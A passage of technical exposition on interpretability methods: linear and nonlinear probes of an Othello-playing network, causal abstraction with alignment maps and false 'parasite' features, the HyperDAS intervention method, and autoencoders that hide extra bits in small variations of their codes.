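This is the exclusive-or example in a trained network. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move, so its colour depends on two variables as b depends on z₁ and z₂. When the same player is to move, "mine" always means the same colour, so a separate linear probe for each player to move could also have decoded the colours.

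The code did contain the board, as the nonlinear probe indicated, but that probe did better than the linear one because of the choice of labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes with the new labels succeed even on a model with one layer. A linear probe's failure is therefore evidence about only one description of a factor, and another description may be just as natural. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron that stores the square of a distance. This is either a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, depending on which quantity one considers basic.

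Both groups also tested whether the model uses the board, which a probe's accuracy cannot show. They changed the hidden state and checked whether the predicted moves became legal for the altered board. When they changed the colour of one disc, the original predictions had an average of 2.72 errors for the new position. The method of Li and colleagues, which follows the gradient of the nonlinear probe, reduced this to 0.12, and adding a single vector from the linear probe reduced it to 0.10. These results are much stronger evidence that the model uses the board than accuracy alone. However, late in the game the model often found the legal moves in a layer before the one that represented the full board, so it probably has other ways of finding them too.

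### Maps that can fit any network

Causal abstraction also relies on such interventions to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers run the network on two inputs. They copy the part of the hidden state that supposedly stores one of the algorithm's variables from one run into the other, then check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. If the variable is spread over many neurons, they first apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, that gives the variable its own coordinates. After copying, they apply the map's inverse to turn the result back into a hidden state the network can use.

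The test is uninformative if the alignment map can be any function, because the map itself can perform the computation attributed to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some such map can match any network to any algorithm. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different hidden states and that, for each output, some hidden state produces it. Roughly, a complex enough map can identify the input from the hidden state, compute the algorithm's variable, and convert the result of the swap into a hidden state that produces the required output.

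Experiments on language models with random weights confirmed this. The task was to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Nonlinear alignment maps passed the swap test 100% of the time, although these models can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. The complexity of the map therefore distinguishes a trained network from a random one when accuracy doesn't. Similarly, a curve of error against probe capacity can distinguish codes that a powerful probe reads equally well.

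Allowing only linear maps avoids this result but does not remove every false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine but has no effect on any later layer. Another direction in the hidden state controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose the added neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the value along the verb direction is −1 for both because both are singular. A third direction lies halfway between these two. Copying the value along it from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence changes the value along the verb direction from −1 to 2, which makes the verb plural. Gender then seems to control whether the verb is singular or plural, even though the model never uses the gender neuron in normal operation.

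The paper also reports such false features in trained models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, found with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. So even when a linear intervention succeeds, researchers still need to check that the model normally connects the two directions.

### When linear probes are too simple

Even when a code is perfectly disentangled, some properties are nonlinear functions of its coordinates. If horizontal and vertical position have separate Gaussian coordinates, h and v, centred on the middle of the frame, a linear probe for the shape's distance from the middle explains none of the variance. The distance is the square root of h² + v², which a small nonlinear probe can compute.

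A factor can also need more than one dimension. A full turn brings an object back to where it started, so a natural code for its angle is a point on a circle. If all angles are equally likely, a linear probe for the angle in degrees explains only 61% of its variance, because the number jumps from 360 to 0 at one point on the circle. Linear probes for the sine and cosine work perfectly, but a researcher has to know that the code is a circle to choose them. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found nonlinear codes for some concepts in trained networks, and linear probes alone would miss those codes.

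One can choose a probe based on how the code will be used. If a linear classifier will use it, a deep probe's success is irrelevant, but if a nonlinear network will use it, a linear probe may underestimate how much the network can recover. Experiments by Dubois and colleagues support choosing the probe from the same class as the model that will use the code.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, combine a powerful search with a restricted intervention. Their network reads a description such as "the country of a city" and searches a language model's hidden states for the place that stores this attribute. To test the result, they swap that part between two texts. The swap should change the country but leave other attributes, such as the language, as they were. Because so flexible a search could produce the right answers without finding the attribute, they limit it in several ways:

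- The network can't see which attribute the text asks about. Otherwise it could intervene in an effective place when a change should occur and do nothing in all other cases.
- During testing, it has to pair each word fragment in one text with at most one in the other.
- It can change only a linear subspace of 128 dimensions out of 4,096.

The pairing rule was important. During training, the network can blend several word fragments, but a penalty discourages this. When the penalty was absent or too strong, the network still scored about 94% if it could blend fragments, but its solutions failed once the pairing rule was applied.

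With suitable settings, HyperDAS averaged 84.7 on the RAVEL benchmark, compared with 76.0 for an earlier method. However, the best version could read an attribute from one place and write it to another. If the attribute had a single location, one would expect reading and writing to follow the same rule. When Sun and colleagues required this, the score fell to 76.9. The restrictions rule out some false solutions, but most of the improvement depends on allowing separate rules for reading and writing, which is hard to reconcile with finding where the attribute is. The linear subspace also excludes curved features, as the paper acknowledges.

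### Bits hidden in small variations

A code can look disentangled and still contain unexpected information. Hoagy Cunningham, in a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an autoencoder that had to compress 2n random bits into n coordinates. An extra term in the loss pushed each coordinate towards the value of one of the first n bits. The encoder learned to copy those bits almost exactly and to encode the other n bits, which had no assigned coordinates, in small variations around the copied values.

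To remove the hidden bits, Cunningham trained eight such autoencoders, froze their decoders, and trained a new encoder whose codes went to a randomly chosen decoder in each batch. All the decoders used the same values for the assigned bits, so the new encoder learned them quickly. But each decoder relied on a different hiding scheme, and most of the hidden information was lost. The method also worked when fewer than one in 50 inputs had assigned values. Cunningham warns that it would fail if separately trained autoencoders happened to hide information in the same way.

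Noise and a penalty on information work against hidden bits more directly. Suppose one coordinate stores a bit a, and a second bit b shifts the coordinate's mean up by 0.01 if b is 1 and down by 0.01 if b is 0. Without noise, a decoder can recover both bits exactly, although a linear probe explains only 0.04% of the variance in b. With noise of σ = 0.1, the decoder still recovers a almost perfectly, but it gets b wrong 46% of the time even if it knows a.

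To reduce that error to 2.3%, the encoder would have to lower σ to 0.005. This would raise the rate by about 3 nats, although the bit b contains at most 0.69 nats of information. If b had its own coordinate, the encoder could reach the same error rate with 0.80 nats. A penalty on information is therefore much larger for hiding b than for storing it openly, provided that a coordinate is free.

If no coordinate is free, the result depends on how much b improves the reconstruction. If b helps the decoder predict only b itself, hiding it does not improve the objective at β = 1 or above, because each nat used to reduce the noise gives the decoder less than one nat about b. But if b changes many pixels, knowing it may improve the reconstruction by far more than 3 nats, and the encoder can still gain by hiding it. Cunningham did not test noise or a penalty on information, so these predictions come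 from the formula for the rate and still need an experiment.
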